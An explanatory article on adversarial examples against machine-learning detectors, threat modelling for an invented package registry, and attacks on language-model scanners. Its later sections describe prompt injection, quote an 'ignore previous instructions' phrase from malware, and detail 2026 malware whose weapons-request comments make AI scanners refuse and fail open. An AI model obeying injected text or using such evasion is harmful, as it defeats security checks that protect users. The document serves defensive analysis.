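# Security implications of adversarial examples for deploying machine learning: denial of service, controlled outputs and unstructured attacks

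## Learned detectors and inputs made to fool them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine learning model give a wrong or harmful answer. The model may be a detector, which is a classifier whose answer decides whether a system flags an item or lets it through. Detectors include spam filters, malware scanners, image matchers that look for known illegal pictures, and safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs and can block them. Engineers usually judge a detector by its error rate on test data that nobody designed to fool it, so that rate is a poor guide to how the detector will perform against an attacker.

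### From input to decision

A learned detector turns an item into numbers, computes a score from them and compares the score with a threshold. A training procedure sets the detector's parameters from labelled examples, whereas older software relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. One example is SpamBayes, the statistical spam filter that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues studied in *The security of machine learning* (2010). It splits a message into tokens (words and word-like strings), scores each token from 0 to 1 by how strongly it indicated spam in the training mail, and combines the token scores into one score for the message. The filter labels the message spam if this score is above an upper threshold, legitimate if it is below a lower threshold, and "unsure" if it is in between.

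A detector of this kind can fail in three ways. A false alarm is a harmless item that it flags as harmful (a false positive). A miss is a harmful item that it lets through (a false negative). A refusal is no answer at all, because the model abstains or because a safeguard stops it. With no attack under way, a SpamBayes filter trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, gave these results per 1,000 messages of each kind:

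| | Labelled legitimate | Labelled spam | "Unsure" (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 legitimate messages | 970 | 0 (false alarms) | 25 |
| 1,000 spam messages | 26 (misses) | 800 | 180 |

The rows do not add up to exactly 1,000 because of rounding in the published percentages.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. If the operator lowers the upper threshold, the filter flags some of the 180 doubtful spam messages, but probably also some of the 25 doubtful legitimate ones, which become false alarms. The effect of a refusal depends on the fallback, which is what the wider system does when the detector gives no answer. Barreno and colleagues treat it as typical for the user to see the unsure messages along with the good ones. Such a system fails open, so the 180 doubtful spam messages reach the inbox along with the 26 that the filter missed, about a fifth of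 all the spam in total. A system that fails closed would hold back all the unsure messages, including the 25 legitimate ones.

### The small-change definition

The best-known formal definition concerns small changes. Let f be a classifier, x an input that f labels correctly, and ε (epsilon) a small number. An adversarial example is an input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

on the understanding that a change of size ε is too small to alter the right answer. The double bars stand for a distance, and there are several to choose from. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, list the three in common use: the number of pixels that differ, the ordinary straight-line distance, and the largest change to any single pixel. The last of these puts no limit on how many pixels change, which turns out to matter a good deal.

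The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give that label. For every network and sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that a person could hardly tell from the original. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Images made to fool one handwritten-digit classifier also fooled others, which misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair.

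Serban and colleagues trace attacks on learned filters to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and after them Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by changing the text of the emails. Much of the literature from before 2013 calls these "evasion attacks". The attacks reported in 2013 were surprising because they required such small changes to the input.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation simple enough to check by hand. Take a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

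score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, every weight is 0.1 in size (some positive, some negative), and the attacker may move each input by at most 0.05. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each move adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the score, so all 1,000 moves add 5. If the detector converts scores to probabilities with a logistic curve, a shift of 5 can move the score from −2.5 to +2.5, which raises the probability from 8% to 92%.

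With 10 inputs instead of 1,000, the same changes would shift the score by only 0.05, too little to notice. In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows with n, while the largest change to any single input stays at ε. Even a small photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so tiny changes to each one can add up to a large shift.

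Random noise of the same size does far less harm, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. If each of the 1,000 inputs moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the typical shift is 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of the attacker's 5. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that reversing a linear classifier's score requires moving each input by twice the size of the score, divided by the sum of the sizes of the weights. For a score of −2.5 and weights whose sizes sum to 100, that is again 0.05.

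The effect is just as large on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model of this kind (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the images before the worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel and 99% after it. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them. They applied the same method to a neural network by treating it as linear near each image. The network misclassified 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

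Researchers disagree about whether linearity explains the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements of how trained networks behave between an image and its altered copy. If linearity were the explanation, both should lie in a region where the network acts as a single linear function, but they did not, and the network was less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear detectors but at best a useful intuition for deep ones, although the attacks work on both.

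### Why a test error rate stops being a probability

SpamBayes missed 2.6% of spam in the test above, so the next spam message has about a 2.6% chance of getting through if it resembles the test mail. This estimate assumes that new inputs are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as the test inputs, which statisticians abbreviate as "i.i.d." Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that an attacker can break both parts of this assumption by sending inputs unlike anything in the test set, and by finding one input that the detector misclassifies and sending it repeatedly.

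An attacker can get past a detector without any skill by trying repeatedly. Suppose a spammer tries 100 unrelated messages on a filter that misses 2.6% of spam, and can see which ones arrive. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.974¹⁰⁰, or about 93%. The spammer then sends only that message, and the campaign's miss rate is 100% until somebody changes the filter. The original 2.6% measurement was correct, but it was an average over many messages, and the spammer is now sending only one that the filter misses.

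A directed search can expose weaknesses that a test with random noise misses. Szegedy and colleagues attacked several small digit-recognition networks, two of which had test errors of about 1.6%. These two networks made no errors when the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the images. Changes computed against each network averaged only about 0.06 in size but produced errors on every image.

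Lowering the test error may not protect a detector, because a model that is rarely wrong can still be easy to fool. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound for one artificial high-dimensional dataset that ties any model's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest mistake. Even a model with a very low error rate on that dataset makes mistakes close to typical inputs. Real malware and photographs do not have the dataset's simple geometry, so the bound does not give a figure for a working scanner.

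Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that finding n failing inputs shows that at least n exist, whereas a security guarantee requires showing that at most n exist. Testing with attacks is still better than testing with random data. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. This measure has the same limitation, because a better attack may later achieve a higher rate.

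### Integrity and availability

Misses and false alarms help different attackers. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) borrows the distinction between attacks on integrity and attacks on availability from computer security. An integrity attack causes a miss, letting something harmful past the detector. An availability attack causes so many errors, both misses and false alarms, that the system becomes unusable. Their 2010 paper narrows availability attacks to denial of service, usually through false alarms, and gives an example of each motive: a virus author wants the virus to get in, while an unscrupulous merchant wants the defences of a rival's web store to block the rival's customers as intruders.

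Denial of service can also let spam through. Barreno and colleagues observe that if enough legitimate mail disappears into the spam folder, the user will probably switch the filter off. They tested an attack of this kind on SpamBayes by adding messages full of common words to the training mail. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the share of legitimate mail that the filter labelled correctly fell from 97% to 47%. That attack corrupts the training data, whereas an adversarial example targets a model that has already been trained. Attacks on availability after training were "not common" in 2010, and the researchers suspected that attackers had easier ways to deny service. Their judgement predates detectors built on chatbots, which attackers can target in new ways, for instance by writing malware to make an AI scanner refuse to examine it.

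Denial of service here means any attack that stops a system from doing its work by forcing refusals, false alarms or delay. A controlled output is a specific wrong answer that the attacker has chosen, and most papers call the attempt to produce one a targeted attack. For a detector with two labels, there is no difference between a chosen wrong answer and any wrong answer, because the only way to be wrong about a harmful item is to pass it. The difference matters when there are many possible answers. Goodfellow gives the example of a door with face recognition, where an intruder gains nothing from being mistaken for another stranger and must be mistaken for a particular person who is allowed in.

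An "unstructured attack" is one that looks like ordinary data and need not be a small change to any existing input. The term is not standard, and most papers call such an input an "unrestricted adversarial example". The formula with ε excludes these inputs, since there may be no original x to measure from, but broader definitions include them. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) counts any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to cause a mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts that wording because what matters for security is that an adversary supplied the input. It also sorts attackers by what they are free to submit, from invisible edits to anything at all. Goodfellow, who coined "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper, now also prefers the broad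 sense. As an example, he photographed an apple in a mesh bag, specifically to find a context strange enough to fool a state-of-the-art vision model. The model returned the single tag "material".

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example narrowly, as a small, well-crafted change to a natural input. So when vendors or researchers claim that a detector resists adversarial examples, it is worth checking which kind they mean. Often the claim covers only changes up to some size ε. For a malware scanner, even ε is hard to interpret, because the attacker has to preserve the program's function, and the number of altered bytes hardly matters.

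### Language models as detectors

A language model can serve as a detector without special training. The operator writes an instruction, such as a request to judge whether an email is fraudulent and answer yes or no, and places the email after it. The model computes a probability for each possible next token given all the text so far, and the operator can compare the probability of "yes" with a threshold or take the answer the model produces. The model processes the instruction and the email as one sequence of tokens, using the same parameters for both, and nothing in the computation marks the email as material to judge rather than obey. A sentence in the email worded as an instruction, such as a request to report the message as harmless, can therefore change the probabilities just as the operator's words do. Prompt injection is text inside the data a language model reads that the model treats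 as an instruction.

Developers try to separate instructions from data by putting markers around the data and by training the model to put the operator's words first. These measures can make injection harder, but the model learns from examples whose words should take priority, and an attacker can look for inputs that fool this learned judgement, as with any other. In a parameterised database query, by contrast, the software passes the command and the data separately, so no string of characters in the data can become part of the command. Language models as usually built have no separate channel for data. The injected text also does not need to be subtle, because in many deployments no person reads it before the model does.

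## Describing the system and its attackers

The risk analysis of a detector starts with written descriptions of the system around it and of each likely attacker. The system description records where outside data enters, which answers the detector can give, what each answer triggers and who gains when an answer is wrong. Without both descriptions, nobody can convert a test result such as "the attack worked in 30% of attempts" into a number of incidents or hours of extra work.

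### Mapping the system

The map of the system should show every model and rule between the arrival of an item and the final decision, along with the assumptions built into each component about the data it receives. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes lessons from examining deployed machine learning systems with millions of users, to which the team from Microsoft and the University of Washington had full access. Many of the vulnerabilities they found came from the ordinary program code that combines the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate does not fix that code. In one recurring problem, a model that should stop invalid inputs lets one through. The models behind it then process data they were never meant to handle, and the attacker can learn something about the system from their odd behaviour.

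The system description should also record how quickly engineers can change the detector. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems that stored a model's outputs for other code to use later. To replace such a model, engineers had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had produced enough data, so known weaknesses went unfixed for long periods. The team found it faster to leave the model alone and guard it with defences that engineers could patch independently.

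*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 components of a typical production system, using the machine learning platforms of Uber and Google as references. The list can serve as a checklist for describing a system. It runs from the store of raw data, through labelling and training, to the server that returns predictions and the monitor that detects falling accuracy. A research prototype usually runs on one machine with a fixed dataset, but a production system retrains on fresh data. Retraining gives attackers a second way to attack the system, since anyone who can influence the fresh data can influence the next model.

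Bitton and colleagues also list eight threats to check against the map. Two concern availability. In one, the attacker causes so many wrong predictions that the model becomes useless, as when an intrusion detector raises constant false alarms. In the other, the attacker submits inputs built to take a long time to process. The other six threats are evading the model, corrupting it, and four ways of extracting private data or the model itself. Extraction matters for a detector even if the model contains no confidential information, because an attacker with a copy can test attacks on it unobserved.

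### An invented package registry

The example system is a package registry, a public site from which programmers download reusable code. The registry and its figures are invented. It receives 10,000 uploads a day, 20 of them malicious, and a machine learning scanner checks each one before publication. The scanner misses 5% of the malicious uploads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A human reviewer spends 10 minutes on every package it flags.

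Outside data reaches the scanner through a package's code, name, description, documentation and list of dependencies. If the registry retrains the scanner on user reports, outside data can also reach it through those reports. If the scanner is a language model, even a code comment can carry a prompt injection. A small table can list the scanner's possible outputs and their consequences.

| Scanner's answer | What the registry does | Who gains from an error |
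|---|---|---|
| Pass | Publishes the package | A malware author, from a miss |
| Flag | Holds the package for a reviewer | A publisher's rival, or anyone who wants to overload the reviewers, from a false alarm |
| Refusal | Applies the fallback | A malware author if the registry fails open; someone who wants to block packages if it fails closed |
| No answer (crash or time-out) | Applies the fallback | A malware author if the registry fails open; someone who wants to block packages if it fails closed |

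With no adversary adapting to the scanner, and no refusals or time-outs, an average day looks like this:

- The scanner misses 20 × 5% = 1 malicious package and catches the other 19.
- It raises 9,980 × 1% ≈ 100 false alarms.
- Reviewers therefore see about 119 alarms, which take 1,190 minutes, or about 20 hours.

The scanner is wrong about just 1% of harmless uploads, but only 16% of the packages it flags are malicious, because harmless uploads outnumber malicious ones by 499 to 1. The same imbalance means that making the scanner more sensitive can add many hours of review for each extra catch. If a lower threshold halved the miss rate but doubled the false alarm rate, the registry would catch one more malicious package every two days and spend about 17 more hours a day on review, or 33 hours for each additional catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people download a malicious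 package before somebody removes it, so the map should include an estimate of that number too.

### Goal, knowledge, attempts and cost

An attacker's goal should correspond to an entry in the last column of the table. The attacker may be able to achieve it without fooling the model at all. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about stop signs in their 2018 paper on the rules of the game for adversarial example research. Knocking a sign over takes no expertise and works on every self-driving car, and the cars' designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. Yet researchers often justify their work by imagining an attacker who subtly alters the sign so that the cars misread it. At the registry, an attacker who steals a trusted publisher's password may not need to fool the scanner if the registry checks trusted publishers less strictly.

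An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box access, which means knowing the model's parameters, to black-box access, which means only being able to send inputs and see answers. Bitton and colleagues divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees a score or only the decision, because an attacker who sees a score can tell whether an attempt came close, and the decision alone gives much less information. An attacker may also train a substitute model on similar data, design an input that fools it, and then try that input on the real target. A publisher at the invented registry sees only whether a package appears, but if the registry uses a scanner that anyone can download, the publisher has white-box access to it.

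To weigh these differences, Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning to compare attributes of attacks in pairs. The experts rated the deployed model's file as the hardest for an attacker to obtain, and data similar to the training set as easy to obtain. Attacks that need only the model's decisions therefore ranked among the most severe. Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, scored relatively low because the attacker must be able to write to that data. The experts also rated denial of service as less severe than tampering or the disclosure of information. They agreed fairly well (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their opinions concern machine learning systems in general, and a registry with three reviewers might reasonably rank denial of service higher.

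The order of moves affects what the defender can learn. If an attacker keeps using the same method, the defender can collect examples and train a new model on them. Gilmer and colleagues note that this fails when the attacker designs each input against the defender's current model, because the examples then change whenever the model does. A vendor's claim that its scanner catches last year's attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who can test new packages against this year's version.

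The number of attempts an attacker can make matters even if the attacker is an expert. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues studied, attackers seldom succeeded the first time, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. They recommend that a system stop processing inputs and returning answers after several wrong inputs. At the registry, the value of such a lockout would depend on how much it costs to open a new account.

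Security engineers call the effort that an attack requires its work factor. Perfect security is rarely possible, so they usually aim to make the work factor exceed the attacker's reward. The work factor depends heavily on how data reaches the model. Evtimov and colleagues compare a cloud service that accepts image files with a system that takes images from its own camera. Changing a file is trivial, but fooling a camera requires a projector or a specially made object. In their experiments with video, such objects worked in some frames and failed in others. The same image model can therefore be adequate for one system and a poor choice for another. Companies make a similar calculation about malware, according to Gilmer and colleagues. They often deploy learned detectors knowing that a motivated attacker could fool them, and use them against known malware families and unsophisticated attackers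 who have little incentive to evade detection.

### What the input must still do

An input that gets past the detector is useful to the attacker only if it still has its intended effect. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by this requirement.

In the most restrictive class, the attacker receives an input that someone else picked at random and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. In 2018, researchers looked for a real product or service whose attackers face this limit and could not find a compelling example. Subtle changes are easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices, but an attacker whose subtle change fails can usually make a larger one or start from a different input.

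The next class of attacker has to preserve the content of a given input but may change it visibly. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a system that matches videos against the original. Viewers need to be able to follow the fight, but they will put up with a cropped picture or an added border because they want the attack to succeed. In practice, pirates have cropped videos, filmed television screens, and hidden whole films inside 360-degree videos. A person who posts intimate images to harass someone is under the same constraint, because the victim must remain recognisable.

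An attacker in the third class can submit anything that does not look suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues imagine people banned from a building where cameras compare every face with a list and guards watch for odd behaviour. Because the guards do not know the banned people by sight, a disguise can differ from the wearer's own face by any amount, as long as it looks like a real, mostly uncovered face.

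Spam and malware belong to the fourth class, where the attacker can build any input that carries particular content or a particular payload. A spam message has to deliver its advertisement, and a malicious program has to run. Spammers draw image advertisements from scratch to avoid filters, and sophisticated malware authors encrypt the payload and randomise the code that decrypts it. Attackers in the fifth class have no constraints on the input. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show its camera anything.

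Three attackers of the invented registry show how the classes apply to one system:

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge and attempts | What the upload must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware author with new accounts | A miss | Sees whether the package appears; can try as often as accounts allow | Run the malicious code |
| Malware author with a publisher's stolen password | A miss in an established package | Sees whether the update appears; has few attempts before the owner notices | Run the malicious code and keep the package working for its users |
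| Saboteur | Enough false alarms to occupy the reviewers | Sees which uploads the registry holds; can try as often as accounts allow | Nothing |

The evidence suggests that attackers mostly use simple methods. Evtimov and colleagues concluded in 2020 that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than computed adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against, though they published no counts. Gilmer and colleagues collected cases from social media in which people had fooled a popular phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Some people used ordinary objects and one used a dachshund in a hot dog costume, presumably without specialist knowledge of machine learning. Such collections are biased because they contain only attacks that somebody noticed or boasted about. They also predate language models that can write and test code, which may have made sophisticated attacks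 easier.

### Are small-change tests worth running?

Most published defences address the most restricted kind of attacker. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers made nearly the same assumptions, namely that the attacker receives a random input from the test data and may change it by at most ε. They knew of no work that used these rules to secure a real system against a realistic attacker. They also found the papers' motivating scenarios unconvincing. If someone alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, a bank teller still compares the image with the transaction. Two papers on malware limited how many of the program's features the attacker could change, but malware authors have no reason to accept that limit.

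The usual distance measures are also an imperfect match for human perception. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person, but for most images it is a large change under all of these measures.

A small experiment shows how narrow the resulting protection can be. Gilmer and colleagues took the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They then changed only the background around each digit, by any amount, so that people could still read the digit. The defended model failed on every image. A cruder attack, which required no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle. The median number of tries before the model made a mistake was six.

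Defences can help some attackers. Many of the defended models made more errors on ordinary test data than undefended ones, so an attacker who submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong would do better against them.

The main argument for small-change tests is that they are a necessary first step. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe robustness to small changes as "necessary but not sufficient", and credit it with letting researchers compare methods numerically. An attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a model that fails the restricted test will fail the realistic one. This reasoning holds only if the real attacker can make the small changes in the test. A malware author has to keep the program working, so a useful small-change test for the registry would make edits that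 preserve the program's behaviour, such as renaming variables.

Small-change robustness is also harder to measure than its simple definition suggests. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. Computing the exact worst case is intractable in general, so researchers report how a model performs against the attacks they tried. If a model appears to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one, for example a white-box attacker better than a black-box one, the test was incomplete, because the stronger attacker could always have copied the weaker one's method.

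Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of the critique and set out his own view in a separate section. He argues that a test on ordinary data assumes that attackers are never present, whereas a test made up entirely of adversarial examples assumes that they always are. The choice between two models should depend on how often attackers appear. Suppose that a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by c and lowers the error rate on attacks by b, and that a share p of all inputs comes from attackers. The defence reduces the total number of errors if

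p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c).

A hypothetical defence that adds 3 percentage points of ordinary errors and removes 30 points of errors under attack reduces total errors only if attackers supply more than 3/33, or about 9%, of the inputs. For one real defence on images, the threshold was 7.1%. If all errors are equally harmful, the hypothetical defence is not worth having for the registry, where only 0.2% of uploads are malicious. It becomes worthwhile there if a miss does more harm than about 50 false alarms, which take a little over eight hours to review at 10 minutes each.

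### When the detector is a language model

The analysis so far assumes that the analyst can specify what counts as a wrong answer and what the attacker may submit. Rando and colleagues argue that both are harder to specify for language models. An image classifier can be tested by letting the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 and counting the misclassifications. There is no comparable test for a chatbot that must never produce harmful text, because nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". There is also no equivalent of the pixel limit, since any text might set off a harmful answer. Some threat models also allow the attacker to retrain the model or delete parts of it.

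Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and this can distort the results. An attack that fools the chatbot may also fool the judge, and the test then records a success for the defence. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge will also score well, even if it is weak. A defence that used the judge itself as its filter would get a perfect score.

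Attacks on language models are also harder to search for. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot adjust it by tiny amounts as with pixels. The mathematical search that works well on images therefore works poorly on text. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that human experts still found stronger attacks on language models than automated methods did. Surviving an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

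Only some of these difficulties apply to a detector. A registry scanner built on a language model still has the four possible answers in the table, and the analyst knows which test packages are malicious, so successful attacks are easy to count. Rando and colleagues make a similar point about prompt injection, where the attacker often has a concrete goal, such as making the model send an unauthorised email. However, the range of possible attacks is still unlimited. The attacker's profile should therefore limit the number of attempts and specify what the package must do once installed, without restricting how its text may change.

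A vendor may also change a hosted model or the filters around it without telling customers. The description of the system should therefore record the model's version, its instructions and the date of each test, and the operator should repeat the tests after every change it learns of.

Rando and colleagues also discuss less pessimistic views. One is that problems have become harder to specify because researchers have finally turned from toy problems to real attackers. Another is that several layers of imperfect defences may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect users, but warn that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complex and secret, and that rare failures become more serious as models become more capable.

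### Ranking the threats

A complete map of the system and a few attacker profiles can yield more possible attacks than anyone has time to test. Lists of attacks do not solve this problem on their own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, with a new edition in 2025. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) says the 2024 edition standardises the terms and describes the main threats but leaves the system's owner to decide which matter most.

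Bitton and colleagues rank attacks by multiplying impact by likelihood. They demonstrate the method on a small made-up company network where the attacker has two ways to make a model give a wrong answer. The direct way is to query the prediction service repeatedly until some input produces a wrong answer. Its likelihood is 0.6 and its impact is 0.33, so its risk is 0.2. The indirect way is to poison the training data. The attacker must break into a web server (likelihood 0.71), exploit a flaw in a database (0.61) and then poison the data (0.35), which gives a combined likelihood of 0.15. Poisoning can deny service as well as tamper with answers, so its impact is 0.66, but its risk is only 0.1, so the company should deal with the direct attack first.

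The ranking of the two attacks depends on a very coarse scale. The paper's general formula assigns 0.71 to attacks that perform poorly, while the worked example assigns them 0.35. The example's value makes more sense, but with the formula's value the indirect attack would also have a risk of 0.2, so the two would tie. Anyone who uses such scores should check whether the ranking stays the same when each input changes by one step.

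FRAME automates more of the work. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire with a particular attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. For each attack on a prepared list, the software multiplies three quantities to get a score from 0 to 10: how feasible the attack is for that attacker, how often similar attacks have succeeded in published experiments, and how much damage it would do. FRAME rescales feasibility to run from 0 for the least feasible attack on the list to 1 for the most feasible. The scores therefore help to rank attacks on one system, but they are not probabilities or expected losses.

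Shapira and colleagues assessed six systems, one of which ranks product reviews for an online shop. For this system, they considered an attacker who poses as a buyer and submits reviews. The highest-scoring attack, at 5.98, was submitting variations of a review and watching where each appears in the list. Training a substitute model on public reviews came next at 5.59. Two attacks that slow the system down scored 2.85 and 2.74, and copying the model scored 2.68.

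The researchers then recalculated the scores as if the shop had retrained its model on adversarial examples, using an attack success rate of 30%. The top attack's score fell to 1.80, which put the slowing attacks in first and second place. This probably exaggerates the benefit of retraining, because the original score already included a success rate and the researchers multiplied it by the new rate instead of replacing the old one. If that attack originally succeeded less than about 63% of the time, a corrected score would leave it in first place.

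Three experts rated FRAME's overall accuracy at an average of 9 out of 10 across the six systems, and the systems' owners agreed with its rankings. However, both groups saw the rankings before judging them, and nobody compared the scores with later incidents. The experts suggested adding a question to the questionnaire about how many queries an attack needs, because a monitoring system may detect an attack that needs many.

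The success rates come from a database of academic papers that a language model helped to compile. A manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. More than half of the publications concern computer vision, so the database probably reflects many of the unrealistic rules that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. Attacks on availability make up only 4% of the records. For a system like the registry, where a saboteur has good reason to overload the reviewers, an estimate from so few experiments is a weak substitute for testing the system itself.

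## Testing whether malware can make an AI scanner refuse

In 2026, security companies found several pieces of malware containing text that seems intended to make AI scanners stop reading. The text has no effect when the malware runs. It is usually a request that a language model should refuse, such as one for help building a nuclear weapon. If the scanner refuses to continue and the system around it fails open, the malware gets through unexamined.

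### How a refusal becomes a miss

The attack has four steps:

1. An attacker adds a comment about nuclear or biological weapons to a malicious file. Comments are notes for human readers, and the computer skips them when it runs the program, so the malware works as before.
2. The scanning program sends the file to a language model with an instruction to judge whether it is dangerous.
3. A safeguard classifier recognises a forbidden topic and cuts off the model's answer.
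4. The scanning program receives no report of anything suspicious, reads "no answer" as "nothing found", and lets the file through.

Cohen (2026) describes this mechanism for the software company JFrog in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. He emphasises that the model may be able to recognise the malware, but the safeguard replaces its analysis with a refusal. This differs from the more familiar kind of prompt injection, which asks the model to report the malware as clean and works only if the model gives that wrong answer.

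A safeguard that examines the whole file can react to forbidden text anywhere in it, so the comment does not have to come first. However, some AI agents read a file piece by piece from the top, and a comment there can stop them before they reach any malicious code.

The fourth step is an easy programming mistake, because a refusal may not look like a failure. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, explains that a safeguard's refusal arrives as a successful response with a refusal code in a separate field. Monitoring software that counts only errors will miss it. If a developer submits files as a batch, the service labels a refused request "succeeded". The example response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* contains no text. If a program searches this empty response for the word "malicious" and defaults to "clean" when the word is absent,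 the file passes.

Refusals also take other forms. The model may decline in prose, without a refusal code, and a request that fails the service's validation checks produces an error. A safeguard can also stop an answer partway through, leaving the program with a partial analysis that may sound harmless because the model had not yet reached the suspicious part. Anthropic tells developers to discard these partial answers.

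### The Hades packages

Malware authors had tried to manipulate AI analysis before. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a sample containing text that instructed models to ignore their previous instructions. The attempt failed against some models, and the sample looked like an experiment.

The 2026 cases began with working malware. On 8 June, attackers published malicious versions of six Python packages for genomics and related research on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, analysed the packages for the security company Endor Labs. They contained a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals passwords and access keys and uses them to spread to other packages. The worm's main script was about 5.4 million bytes long. Lines 1 to 99 were a comment written to look like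 a classified briefing, with requests for instructions for biological and nuclear weapons, and the malicious code was all on line 101.

PyPI quarantined the six packages 3 to 23 minutes after publication. The first stolen data had reached the attackers by then, but Raj does not suggest that the comment contributed to this. He also notes that the attackers had uploaded the packages with an unusual program, a warning sign that a comment inside the files could not hide.

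*Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, from Socket, another security company, places these packages in a larger campaign. Socket listed 23 new malicious package versions, including the six, and had counted 471 across PyPI and the JavaScript registry npm. Counts for the June wave differ by source, and SecurityWeek cites the company StepSecurity's figure of at least 29 packages. None of these totals measures how many files contain the weapons comment, and at least one package on Socket's list did not include the script that carries it.

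Socket wrote that the comment could cause a refusal, confusion or a premature verdict "in weak pipelines", meaning those that feed the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Other methods still worked, such as searching the code for known patterns or observing what it does when it runs. The security writer Bruce Schneier repeated these limits when he reported the case (Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*). The commentary *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026) instead states as fact that the comment stopped scanners, but it does not name any scanner that refused a Hades file.

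### One file in several set-ups

JFrog carried out the most direct test of the technique. Its researchers gave one file from the Shai-Hulud campaign to several models in the ways that people commonly use them: in a chatbot, through an API (the interface that other programs use), inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer. The results were as follows:

| Model | Set-up | Result |
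|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every set-up tried | The safeguard blocked the analysis |
| Gemini | API | The safeguard blocked the analysis |
| Gemini | Chatbot | The model identified the malware |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Set-up not specified | The models read to the end and reported both the planted text and the hidden code |
| Qwen | Local computer | The model read to the end and reported both the planted text and the hidden code |

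In the blocked cases, the researchers saw the model begin to point out the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text, before the safeguard replaced the whole answer with a refusal, so a more capable model would not have helped.

Gemini handled the file in its chatbot but refused it through the API, so a test has to use the same interface and settings as the real scanner. Cohen warns that the results apply to particular configurations and will change as vendors adjust their safeguards. The table shows that such refusals happened, but readers can't estimate from it how often to expect them, because Cohen does not report the model versions or how many times the researchers repeated each trial.

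An academic test from two months earlier got a different result with Claude. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that comments and other inactive text, including text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. In all seven tests, the model identified the text as unused code or as prompt injection. Seven tests is a small sample, and a text that works a third of the time would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. The difference from JFrog's result could also be due to the wording of the text, the model version or the safeguards.

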